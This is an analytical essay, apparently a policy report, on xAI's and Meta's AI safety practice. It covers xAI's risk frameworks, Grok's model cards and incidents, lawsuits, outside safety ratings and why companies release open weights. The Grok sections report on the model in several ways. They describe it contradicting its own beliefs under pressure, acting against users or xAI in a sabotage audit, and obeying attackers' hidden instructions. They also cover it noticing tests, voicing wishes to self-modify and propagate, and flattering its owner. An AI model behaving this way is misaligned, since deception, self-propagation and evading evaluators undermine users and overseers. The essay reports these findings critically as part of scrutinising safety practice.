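Grok 4 exceeded all six limits, but that doesn't show that it would have failed. GPT-4 had already scored 82% on the test of hazardous biology knowledge, so a limit of 65% made sense only for a model that refused to answer many of the questions. To find out whether Grok 4 met the limits, xAI would have had to run the tests with the model's safeguards on, and it did not publish such scores.

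The draft didn't apply to Grok 4. It covered only models "not currently in development", and Grok 4's training began around September 2024, according to xAI's data disclosure attached to the December framework. The first main version the draft could have covered was Grok 4.1, which began training around May 2025, but the August version had replaced the draft by the time Grok 4.1 was released.

### Loss of control as a test of lying

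From August 2025 until June 2026, xAI's only numerical limit on loss of control was based on MASK, a 1,000-question test of honesty. Testers put a model in a situation that rewards lying, record its answer, then ask it separately what it believes. The score is the share of cases in which the answer contradicts the belief, and xAI required it to be below 50%. Grok 4 scored 43%, even with an instruction to be honest in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

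AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called it "crazy" to treat meeting that limit as a sign of acceptable risk. The criticism is fair, because a model could be honest in every conversation and still resist being shut down, and one that lies 43% of the time under pressure is hardly reassuring. The limit also fits poorly with Musk's own plan. He says forcing an AI to lie could make it dangerous, yet his company would release a model that contradicted its own beliefs in almost half of these cases.

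The measures xAI dropped after the draft were closer to what Musk fears. They would have tested whether a model values gaining power, spreading systems like itself, or protecting its values from change. By August, xAI was calling exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and it kept that wording in June 2026. Musk can expect a disaster without knowing how it would happen. But if he puts the odds at 10% to 20%, he has a strong reason to want more measures of the warning signs than xAI kept.

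xAI soon exceeded its remaining limit. Eight days after publishing the August framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that was dishonest in about 72% of cases on MASK. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. An updated copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the limit had no exception for particular uses. Programming is also a strange use to exempt, since a programming agent can run commands and change files, which a chatbot often can't.

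### What xAI published with each Grok

| Release | Safety results or model card | What xAI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1, November 2023 | Short card at launch | General ability; early users tried to provoke bad answers |
| Grok-1.5, Grok-2 and Grok 3 | None known | |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 20 August, 42 days later | Refusals, hijacking, honesty, political bias, persuasion, biology, chemistry, hacking |
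| Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | Same day | Much the same as for Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.20, February 2026 | 7 April, at least five weeks later | The same areas, plus sabotage and awareness of being tested |
| Grok 4.3, 17 April 2026 | Unclear | |
| Grok 4.5, 8 July 2026 | 14 July, six days later | Mostly ability; also refusals, hacking, biology, bias, honesty |
| Grok 4.6, 12 August 2026 | Same day, corrected five days later | Similar to Grok 4.5, without the bias test |
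| Grok 4.7, 21 September 2026 | Unclear; some results at launch | Blocking harmful biology and hacking requests |

In the first unclear case, Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* links to a model card in Google's own catalogue, which might not contain any safety tests. In the second, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceX announced record scores for Grok 4.7 on two tests of blocking malicious requests. One of them, HackerBench, is the company's own.

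The delay to Grok 4's safety report was the longest of known length and drew the most criticism. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted the launch with Musk's remark that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Both worked for competitors, which had sometimes published reports late too. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI published the results in August.

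Those results were important enough that the public should have had them in July. On the virology test, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, about three times the expert average. xAI responded with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, and it reported that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests. But xAI tested the service as it was in August. In the card, it credits much of the improvement to refusal rules in the system prompt, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says the company apparently added those rules late that month. The card therefore doesn't show how Grok 4 handled harmful requests in its first weeks.

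xAI's next cards came faster. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company again concluded that the model presented a low risk of misuse and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test from the two earlier cards, which helps readers compare the models.

### The fullest tests of control, and their disappearance

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains the company's most serious published work on loss of control. It used an automated tool, adapted from one that Anthropic had released, to put Grok in detailed scenarios that pressed it to misbehave. Outside testers also examined an early version for deception and scheming.

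| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 58 points | 19 points |
| Acts against a user in the audit | 23% | 14% |
| Acts against xAI in the audit | 12% | 4% |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent | 14% | 30% |
| Follows an attacker's hidden instructions | 2% | 33% |
| Helps with misuse when its system prompt encourages it | 16% | 32% |

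The results in the top four rows favour Musk's plan. In 2023 he said he wanted Grok to be "confidently wrong" less often, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank by two-thirds. The results in the last three rows got worse. xAI attributed the increase in the last row to Grok following system prompts more closely, including malicious ones. The figures for agents come from separate cards, so differences in the test set-up may explain part of the change. xAI concluded that with safeguards Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models, but didn't explain how it reconciled this with the worse results.

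The audit used extreme scenarios. In some, an operator planned something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village, and the testers watched whether Grok acted against the operator without being asked. An AI that interferes in such cases, as many people would want it to, may also overrule people when it has misread the situation.

xAI also asked Grok what it would do without any duties or constraints. Grok expressed a wish to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. An answer to such a question is weak evidence of what a model would do, because it may only be repeating stories about AI. But Musk expects a curious AI to protect humanity because people are interesting, and the wishes that xAI reported include exploration and self-propagation, with no mention of people. The draft framework had proposed limits on how much a model valued spreading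 systems like itself, so xAI had once considered measuring exactly this.

xAI's method of correcting such tendencies has a weakness too. During training, another language model judges how bad Grok's behaviour is and lowers its reward accordingly. This can teach a model to behave better or to misbehave where the judge won't notice, which is close to Mowshowitz's worry about the debuggers Musk described to Patel. Grok mentioned that it might be in a test in 9% of the audit's cases, and xAI acknowledged that it could also recognise tests without mentioning them.

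The next two cards report no audit of this kind. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's new trading name, SpaceXAI, states that its primary purpose is to describe the model's abilities. The company measured how well Grok 4.5 could help train and evaluate new versions of itself and presented the result as a selling point, whereas Meta had tested much the same ability as a danger.

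SpaceXAI reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but this can't be compared with Grok 4.20's 27% because the company had changed the scoring so that obvious role-playing no longer counted as lying. That may be a sensible correction, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from it without scoring both models the same way. SpaceXAI also called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", so the limit xAI had set in 2025 was no longer a pass/fail threshold.

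SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry was below the safety thresholds in the company's framework, but the published framework contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, and Meta had rated it high for biological and chemical risk, although Meta relied more on other tests. Both companies may have had good reasons for their ratings, but SpaceXAI did not publish the numbers needed to check its rating.

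The misuse results look better. With safeguards on, Grok 4.5 answered about 2% of the dangerous biology questions and 3% of the chemistry ones, and Grok 4.6 answered none. Both models would probably have met the old limit of 1 in 20. On HackerBench, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or ambiguous requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI also had outside testers confirm its findings about the model's hacking abilities with safeguards removed.

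### How a few instructions changed Grok

Grok's best-known failures came from its instructions. On 14 May 2025, it started telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, review every change to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

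Eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, attacked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, and on 12 July it apologised. It blamed an update to the code around the underlying model, not the model itself. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI removed the code. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

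This incident tests Musk's truth-seeking plan. He regards political correctness as a main source of dishonesty in AI, but when Grok was under instructions to defy political correctness and copy the people around it, it repeated old lies about Jews. Even if xAI was right about the cause, the explanation is not very comforting, because Musk's plan depends on an AI whose values hold when nobody can correct it, and a few sentences changed Grok's apparent values within hours.

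Grok has also deferred to Musk. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted that Grok 4 gave weight to posts by X users, including Musk. xAI said it had stopped the model from looking up his opinions. In November 2025, though, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated it with their prompts.

xAI's sycophancy tests would not have caught this. They measure whether Grok abandons a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, for example about which elements are in baking soda. Grok can pass such a test and still flatter its owner. The bias test for Grok 4.5 came closer, because it checked whether the model framed facts in favour of one side of a dispute. Grok 4.5 showed bias in 20.4% of cases, and the company left the test out of the next card. In July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted Musk as calling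 Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking".

### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or without clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

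Governments acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general announced an investigation two days later, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. In early February, French police searched X's Paris office as part of an investigation that had begun before the scandal. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries the same month.

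xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, which reduced the number of images but left the ability on sale. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Reuters journalists found in February that Grok would still sometimes make sexualised images of people, even when told that they had not consented.

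This was a failure of ordinary product safety. Making Grok more accurate or honest through a truth-seeking rule wouldn't have prevented it, because a request to undress someone in a photograph isn't a question with a true answer. A company could be right about how to make superintelligence safe and still make this mistake.

The incident shows more about how xAI responds to warnings. In May 2025, Wiggers had already mentioned a report that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. xAI therefore had more than seven months to prevent a simple, visible and much-criticised harm, and then made this capability available on a far larger scale. Its safety framework was little help because it concentrates on events that cause mass casualties or enormous damage.

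The Grok Build uploads of July 2026 were also an ordinary product failure. The danger came from how xAI had programmed the tool to handle users' files, and would have been the same with a perfectly honest model. xAI responded better this time, stopping the uploads within about a day.

### What incidents reveal about catastrophe

xAI's best defence is that Grok fails in public. The company wrote in its 2025 frameworks that Grok's presence on X lets people see its answers and lets xAI respond rapidly. Other companies' chatbots talk mostly in private, where a similar failure may go unnoticed, so counting scandals is not a fair way to compare laboratories. The July posts support this defence in part, because users noticed the problem within hours. xAI's practice of publishing its prompts also helped outsiders look for the cause.

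Public scrutiny works only for harm that people can see. Users of X won't see a conversation in which a terrorist gets help with a pathogen, and they may not be able to tell that a model is hiding its aims. xAI itself pointed out that private use limits what outsiders can report.

These incidents are also weak evidence of whether Grok could cause a catastrophe, because how offensive a model is doesn't show how dangerous it is. They are better evidence of whether xAI reviews changes before they reach millions of people, whether its managers act on warnings, and whether its fixes last. xAI would need to do these things well to deal with a model that tried to evade control. In May 2025 it promised to review changes to Grok's instructions, but in July a code update restored old ones. That is a reason to doubt that xAI is ready for a more serious failure, though its biology results suggest it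 may guard against weapons risks more carefully than against offensive posts.

### The safety team and the SpaceX merger

CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who led parts of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before the image scandal. In February, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, and another said that Musk saw safety as censorship. The departures were public, but people who leave a company unhappily may exaggerate. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research.

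Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job, and that Tesla and SpaceX made safe products without a separate safety team. LeCun had made nearly the same argument about jet engines, and Musk's version has the same weakness. xAI could launch Grok 4 without the kind of government licence SpaceX needs to launch a rocket. A rocket explosion is also obvious, whereas xAI's engineers could easily miss a dangerous ability in a model unless someone had the job of looking for it.

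SpaceX bought xAI that same month and has since become a listed company. Musk argued in 2023 that xAI would be freer to pursue safety because it was private, so by his reasoning the change should make safety harder. But a listed company has to tell investors about serious risks, which could give outsiders information that xAI never published. The effects so far are mixed. The framework has a clearer rule for release, and the known model cards have arrived faster, but the company stopped reporting its sabotage audit.

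xAI also launched three main versions of Grok between 8 July and 21 September, at intervals of 35 and 40 days. In 2023 Musk said that spending a year to make human-level AI safe was "probably worthwhile". Grok may not have reached that level, so this pace doesn't necessarily contradict him, but it leaves little time to study one model before the next arrives. Judging by what it has published, xAI has followed Musk's plan most closely in helping others check Grok's honesty, by releasing its prompts and some useful results. It has followed the plan least closely on the debugging tools he described to Patel, which don't appear in any of these cards or frameworks.

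In September 2026 SpaceX signed voluntary commitments on AI with President Trump. They would mean more if outsiders could see the thresholds mentioned in the Grok 4.6 card and the tests behind them, and could find out who can stop a launch. xAI assigns each danger to a "risk owner" in its framework, but doesn't say whether any risk owner could overrule Musk.

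## The leaders' positions on AI laws, and outside safety ratings

A leader's position on an AI law that would bind his own company is better evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is than a remark on a podcast. Musk and Zuckerberg can change their companies' safety rules whenever they like, but by supporting such a law they would accept burdens that they could have avoided and can't remove themselves. Opposing the law is much weaker evidence, because most companies oppose burdensome rules whatever their leaders think of the danger.

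### The pause letter and SB 1047

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, so signing fit a long-standing concern. xAI could also have complied without changing its plans, because it was about two weeks old and even the model it launched that November was weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to stop training more powerful systems.

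LeCun refused to sign the letter and said he disagreed with its premise. Meta's first LLaMA was weaker than GPT-4, so a pause would have given Meta time to catch up. His refusal is therefore modest evidence that he meant what he said about existential risk.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test of the leaders' positions because it would have bound both companies. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled.

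Musk endorsed California's SB 1047 on X in August 2024. He called it a "tough call" that would upset some people, and said he had argued for regulating AI for more than 20 years. xAI was building the data centre for Grok 3, a model that would probably have crossed the bill's threshold. The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing, but he could have stayed silent and let others argue for it. His endorsement is the best evidence in his record on legislation that his fear of AI is sincere.

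Meta lobbied against the bill, arguing that a developer can't be responsible for everything other people do with an open model, and that the liability would discourage open releases. LeCun said governments should regulate uses of AI and leave research alone. He thought the bill was based on imaginary existential risks and would hurt the start-ups and universities that depend on open models.

The objection about liability was serious, and legislators addressed part of it. They limited the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control, and made anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. The bill would not have covered the largest Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the threshold. For later models, it would have turned something like Zuckerberg's safety condition into a legal duty that the state's attorney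 general could enforce in court. Meta was therefore opposing an outside check on a promise that Zuckerberg had made voluntarily four months before Musk endorsed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the most expensive models.

### xAI in court

xAI did not follow up on Musk's endorsement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists no public position by xAI on three later state laws about advanced AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic publicly backed the California and Illinois laws, even though it would have to comply with them. xAI instead sued three states over other AI laws.

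xAI first sued in December 2025, over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) considered the law modest on its face but the case worth following for its constitutional arguments. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law, citing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

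In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. The company argued that the law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Five weeks after the lawsuit, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Legislators had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuit may not have been the reason for the repeal.

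The third suit is the hardest to defend. xAI filed it in July 2026, about six months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, to challenge Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic intimate body parts to a picture that did not show them. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation, so a filter that let through 100 such images could cost xAI $50 million. The company argued that the law restricts too much speech. The court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not rule on whether the ban is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

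None of the three laws was mainly about catastrophic risk, and xAI did not sue over SB 53, which is mainly about that risk. The company made a similar distinction in Europe in July 2025. Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Musk can therefore say that his company accepts rules about catastrophic risk and resists rules about data and speech. The suit over AB 2013 still conflicts with his wish for xAI to be "actually open".

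### Meta's code, money and requests

Meta refused to sign any chapter of the European code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was on the wrong path and that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, and Kitson notes that the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta had lobbied in 2022 and 2023 for lighter duties on general-purpose models and exemptions for open-source ones, according to the Future of Life Institute.

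In the United States, Meta argued in 2025 that federal law should override state AI laws. It opposed the RAISE Act through trade groups, and a trade group that includes Meta and Google opposed SB 315. A trade group's position is weaker evidence of a company's views than the company's own letter, because the group speaks for many members.

Meta has also put its own money into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It founded them in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that it was preparing to spend $65 million this way. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a committee co-founded by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, opposes what it calls burdensome regulation and has raised more than $125 million. Meta's $65 million is a large sum in state politics,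 but about a two-thousandth of the capital spending it planned for 2026. It would be a good investment if it prevented one expensive law, so it is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg believes.

Musk spent far more on politics, though not mainly on AI, including more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. Musk had many other reasons to back Trump, but by spending that much he showed that AI regulation was not decisive for him.

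In the August 2026 essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, and that even a two-month advantage is extremely valuable. He therefore preferred his plan for early government access over a fixed review period. He acknowledged that taking more time could be safer when American companies are further ahead. He also asked for faster construction of power plants and data centres, and for continued export controls on chips. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) described the essay as part of a coordinated media campaign that included a newspaper opinion piece the month before.

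His request about distillation is the most convenient for Meta. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reports that the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Zuckerberg replied that developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, so it had more to learn from their models than they had from Meta's. But two months later, the licence for Muse Spark Open did not clearly give other developers the same freedom.

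His opposition to restricting foreign open models, however, could hurt Meta, because a ban on Chinese models would have removed Muse Spark Open's strongest competitors from the US market. He may have feared that such a ban would later spread to all open models, but his position fits his stated belief in wide access better than it fits Meta's immediate interest.

| Position | Fits the speaker's stated view of risk | Fits the company's interest |
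|---|---|---|
| Musk signs the pause letter | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun refuses to sign it | Yes | Probably not in the short term |
| Musk supports SB 1047 | Yes | Mostly not |
| xAI takes no position on SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 | No | Yes |
| xAI signs only the safety chapter of the EU code | Yes | Partly |
| xAI sues California and Minnesota | Not about catastrophe | Yes |
| xAI sues Colorado | Fits Musk's view of political correctness | Yes |
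| Meta opposes SB 1047, refuses the EU code and funds friendly candidates | Yes | Yes |
| Zuckerberg opposes delays to releases | Yes | Yes |
| Zuckerberg opposes bans on foreign open models | Yes | Mostly not |

We can learn little from a position that a leader would take whether he was sincere or self-interested, and most of Meta's positions are of this kind. Meta would have fought SB 1047 whether Zuckerberg sincerely believed that openness is safer or only wanted to avoid liability. Musk's record is more informative because he supported one bill at some disadvantage to himself, but his company then passed up three chances to do so again.

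### What the outside graders found

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index came out in July 2026. Meta got a D+ and xAI an F.

| Area | Meta | xAI | Best of nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D− | C+ |
| Current harms | D− | F | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C− | D | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | B+ |
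| Overall | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) |

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know against fixed standards, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades for each area, counting an A as 4 points, then averages the six areas to get the overall score. It rounds that score down to a letter grade, so xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points and Meta earned its D+ by 0.02.

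The reviewers credited Meta with strong threat modelling, but criticised it for giving its board no power over releases, not having its framework audited, and not disclosing its thresholds. The last complaint is fair for biology but not for hacking, where Meta has published a numerical trigger. They also marked Meta down for its record on children's safety and for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. They criticised xAI for the sexualised images, "gaping holes" in its testing, and a lack of evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

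| Edition | Companies graded | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | F | D− |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | D | D |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | D | D |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | D+ | F |

Some of this movement comes from changes in the test. The 2026 edition added indicators for major incidents and military use, and the incidents indicator was bound to hurt xAI after the image scandal. Meta answered the questionnaire in 2026, while xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. One indicator also covers whether a company prevents fine-tuning from removing its model's safeguards, which is very hard for an open model. The institute assessed Meta on Muse Spark, its first closed flagship, so closing the model may have improved Meta's grade.

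### Objections to the grades

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report or easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Google DeepMind complained in 2025 that the index left out some of the company's safety work.

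The institute also campaigns on AI. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of the ten indicators for information sharing gives companies credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, and another for endorsing its statement against superintelligence. A company can be careful and still disagree with that statement, which is a reason to look at the separate areas before the overall grade. The outside panel limits the institute's influence, however, and Musk's past donation evidently did not lead to a good result for xAI.

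The evidence for the ratings stops on 3 June 2026, before Meta published Muse Spark Open or Zuckerberg announced the directors' new role. That role includes reviewing whether each release meets the safety criteria, which would address part of the panel's complaint. The grading sheets list Grok 4.1 as xAI's model, although the company had published its much fuller safety card for Grok 4.20 in April.

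Two other raters also scored Meta above xAI. In July 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored Meta's risk management at 22% and xAI's at 18%, but both companies have since replaced the frameworks it judged. The *AI Safety Index* uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its areas, so the two ratings aren't fully independent. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 is more independent. It gave Meta 31 points out of 100 and xAI 14, which tied for the lowest score among 13 companies. The average was 41. That index measures disclosure, so a company could score well even if its model were unsafe.

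Musk puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and Zuckerberg has mostly treated extreme risks as distant, yet xAI has the lower score in all three ratings. Two companies are too few to suggest that worried leaders run less careful laboratories. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives odds at least as high as Musk's, and his company came first in the 2026 index. Meta and xAI both got an F in existential safety, the area closest to Musk's fears. Meta's grade roughly fits its leaders' statements, but xAI's is much harder to reconcile with Musk's. The panel noted a "gap between Musk's communications and corporate communications/actions".

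## Whether market position predicts openness better than stated views

Meta and xAI may have chosen which weights to publish for business reasons, whatever their leaders believed about risk. A company loses little by giving a model away if it is behind its rivals or earns its money from something else, but it could lose a lot if it depends on selling access to that model. If this pattern also holds for companies whose leaders disagree about the dangers of AI, market position may predict which companies publish their weights better than anything their leaders say.

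### What a company gains and loses by publishing weights

A free model raises demand for whatever people use with it. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when good models are free, and it publishes the weights of its own Nemotron models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares open-weight releases with the spread of open-source software in the 1990s. Microsoft was hostile to the free operating system Linux at first, then made money by running it for customers on its cloud. Taboga argues more generally that a company that controls the computers, the distribution or the customers benefits when everything around them gets cheaper.

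Free models also threaten rivals that sell little besides models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35% and 17% within days. Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, lost about 1%. Taboga cautions that other news was moving markets that week. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) similarly distinguishes OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the best model, from Meta, which can use a model as a tool for other goals.

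Openness attracts developers too. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi 2025) compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with 4,800 other programmers before and after Meta released the first LLaMA, and found that the researchers became more active. Habibi doesn't claim to have measured LLaMA's exact effect, because so much else was happening in AI that spring. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and, according to Interconnected, got so little attention that the company decided to open later ones.

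The main cost is that other companies can host the model and keep the revenue. Moonshot has tried to recover some of that revenue through a stricter licence for Kimi K3. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence requires a hosting company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a deal with Moonshot. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue in some deals, according to a Reuters report relayed by Exploring ChatGPT.

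The next table uses invented annual figures to show how these gains and losses combine. In this example, other hosts take 40% of a company's sales once the weights are public. The figures exclude the cost of running the model.

| Company | Sales of access | Lost to other hosts | Gain to its other business | Net result of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI laboratory | $1 billion | $400 million | $50 million | −$350 million |
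| Advertising company with few paying developers | $50 million | $20 million | $300 million | +$280 million |
| The same company once its model sells well | $1 billion | $400 million | $300 million | −$100 million |
| The same, collecting 30% of the hosts' sales | $1 billion | $280 million | $300 million | +$20 million |

The advertising company changes its policy twice in this example, though its leader's view of risk could stay the same. The 40% is a guess. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% to 23% between January and July 2026. But Taboga's figures also show that use of those models nearly tripled, because the market grew so fast.

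Habibi tested part of the rule on 86 models. For every 10 points a model scored above the best open model on a 100-point knowledge test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. After he adjusted for quality, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to release a model openly than other for-profit companies. A model's absolute score made almost no difference once he accounted for its lead over the best open model.

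Safety could still be the motive, although that last result seems to count against it because danger should grow with ability. A model's lead over the best open one is also a rough measure of marginal risk, the danger that its release would add, so a company that worried only about marginal risk would produce the same pattern in Habibi's data.

### Leaders who disagree and companies that act alike

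The table gives each model's rank at the time and the reason its developer gave.

| Model | Date | Rank | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Second to GPT-4 among models sold through an API, by Mistral's account | Closed | Sales would pay for research |
| Google's Gemma | From February 2024 | Well below Google's own Gemini | Open; Gemini stayed closed | To help developers build AI responsibly |
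| OpenAI's gpt-oss | August 2025 | Best American open model, behind two Chinese ones | Open | To let the world build on American AI with democratic values |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Behind the leading closed models | Open | To put AI in people's hands |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Fourth overall and first among open models | Open after 12 days | "Advancing Open Intelligence" |
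| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | First on 4 of the 16 tests Alibaba published | Closed | None at launch |

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed talk of human-level AI as a kind of religion. Yet all three companies have sold their strongest model as a closed service while publishing weaker ones.

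Mistral is the most useful comparison because Mensch ran it throughout. It withheld the weights of one model when it claimed second place and released those of another when it had fallen behind, and his opinion of catastrophic risk can't explain the difference. In October 2026 Mistral announced Large 4, but Lambert noted that Meta had published the stronger Muse Spark Open before Mistral released its own weights.

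OpenAI's release of gpt-oss also fits the rule. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, Altman said his company had been on the wrong side of history on open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August and launched the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. The model it gave away therefore competed more with Chinese open models than with OpenAI's own best product.

Anthropic fits the rule less well. It sells access to leading models, so the rule correctly predicts that it would keep those closed. But OpenAI and Google are in much the same position and have released the weights of weaker models to attract developers, whereas Anthropic has not released even those of old models it no longer sells. The high odds Dario Amodei gives of catastrophe may explain this better than market position.

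### Moonshot and Alibaba, the wrong way round

In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba did roughly the opposite of what the rule predicts. Moonshot depends on its models and had one of the best in the world. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, above GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot published the weights anyway and charged for access through its own API.

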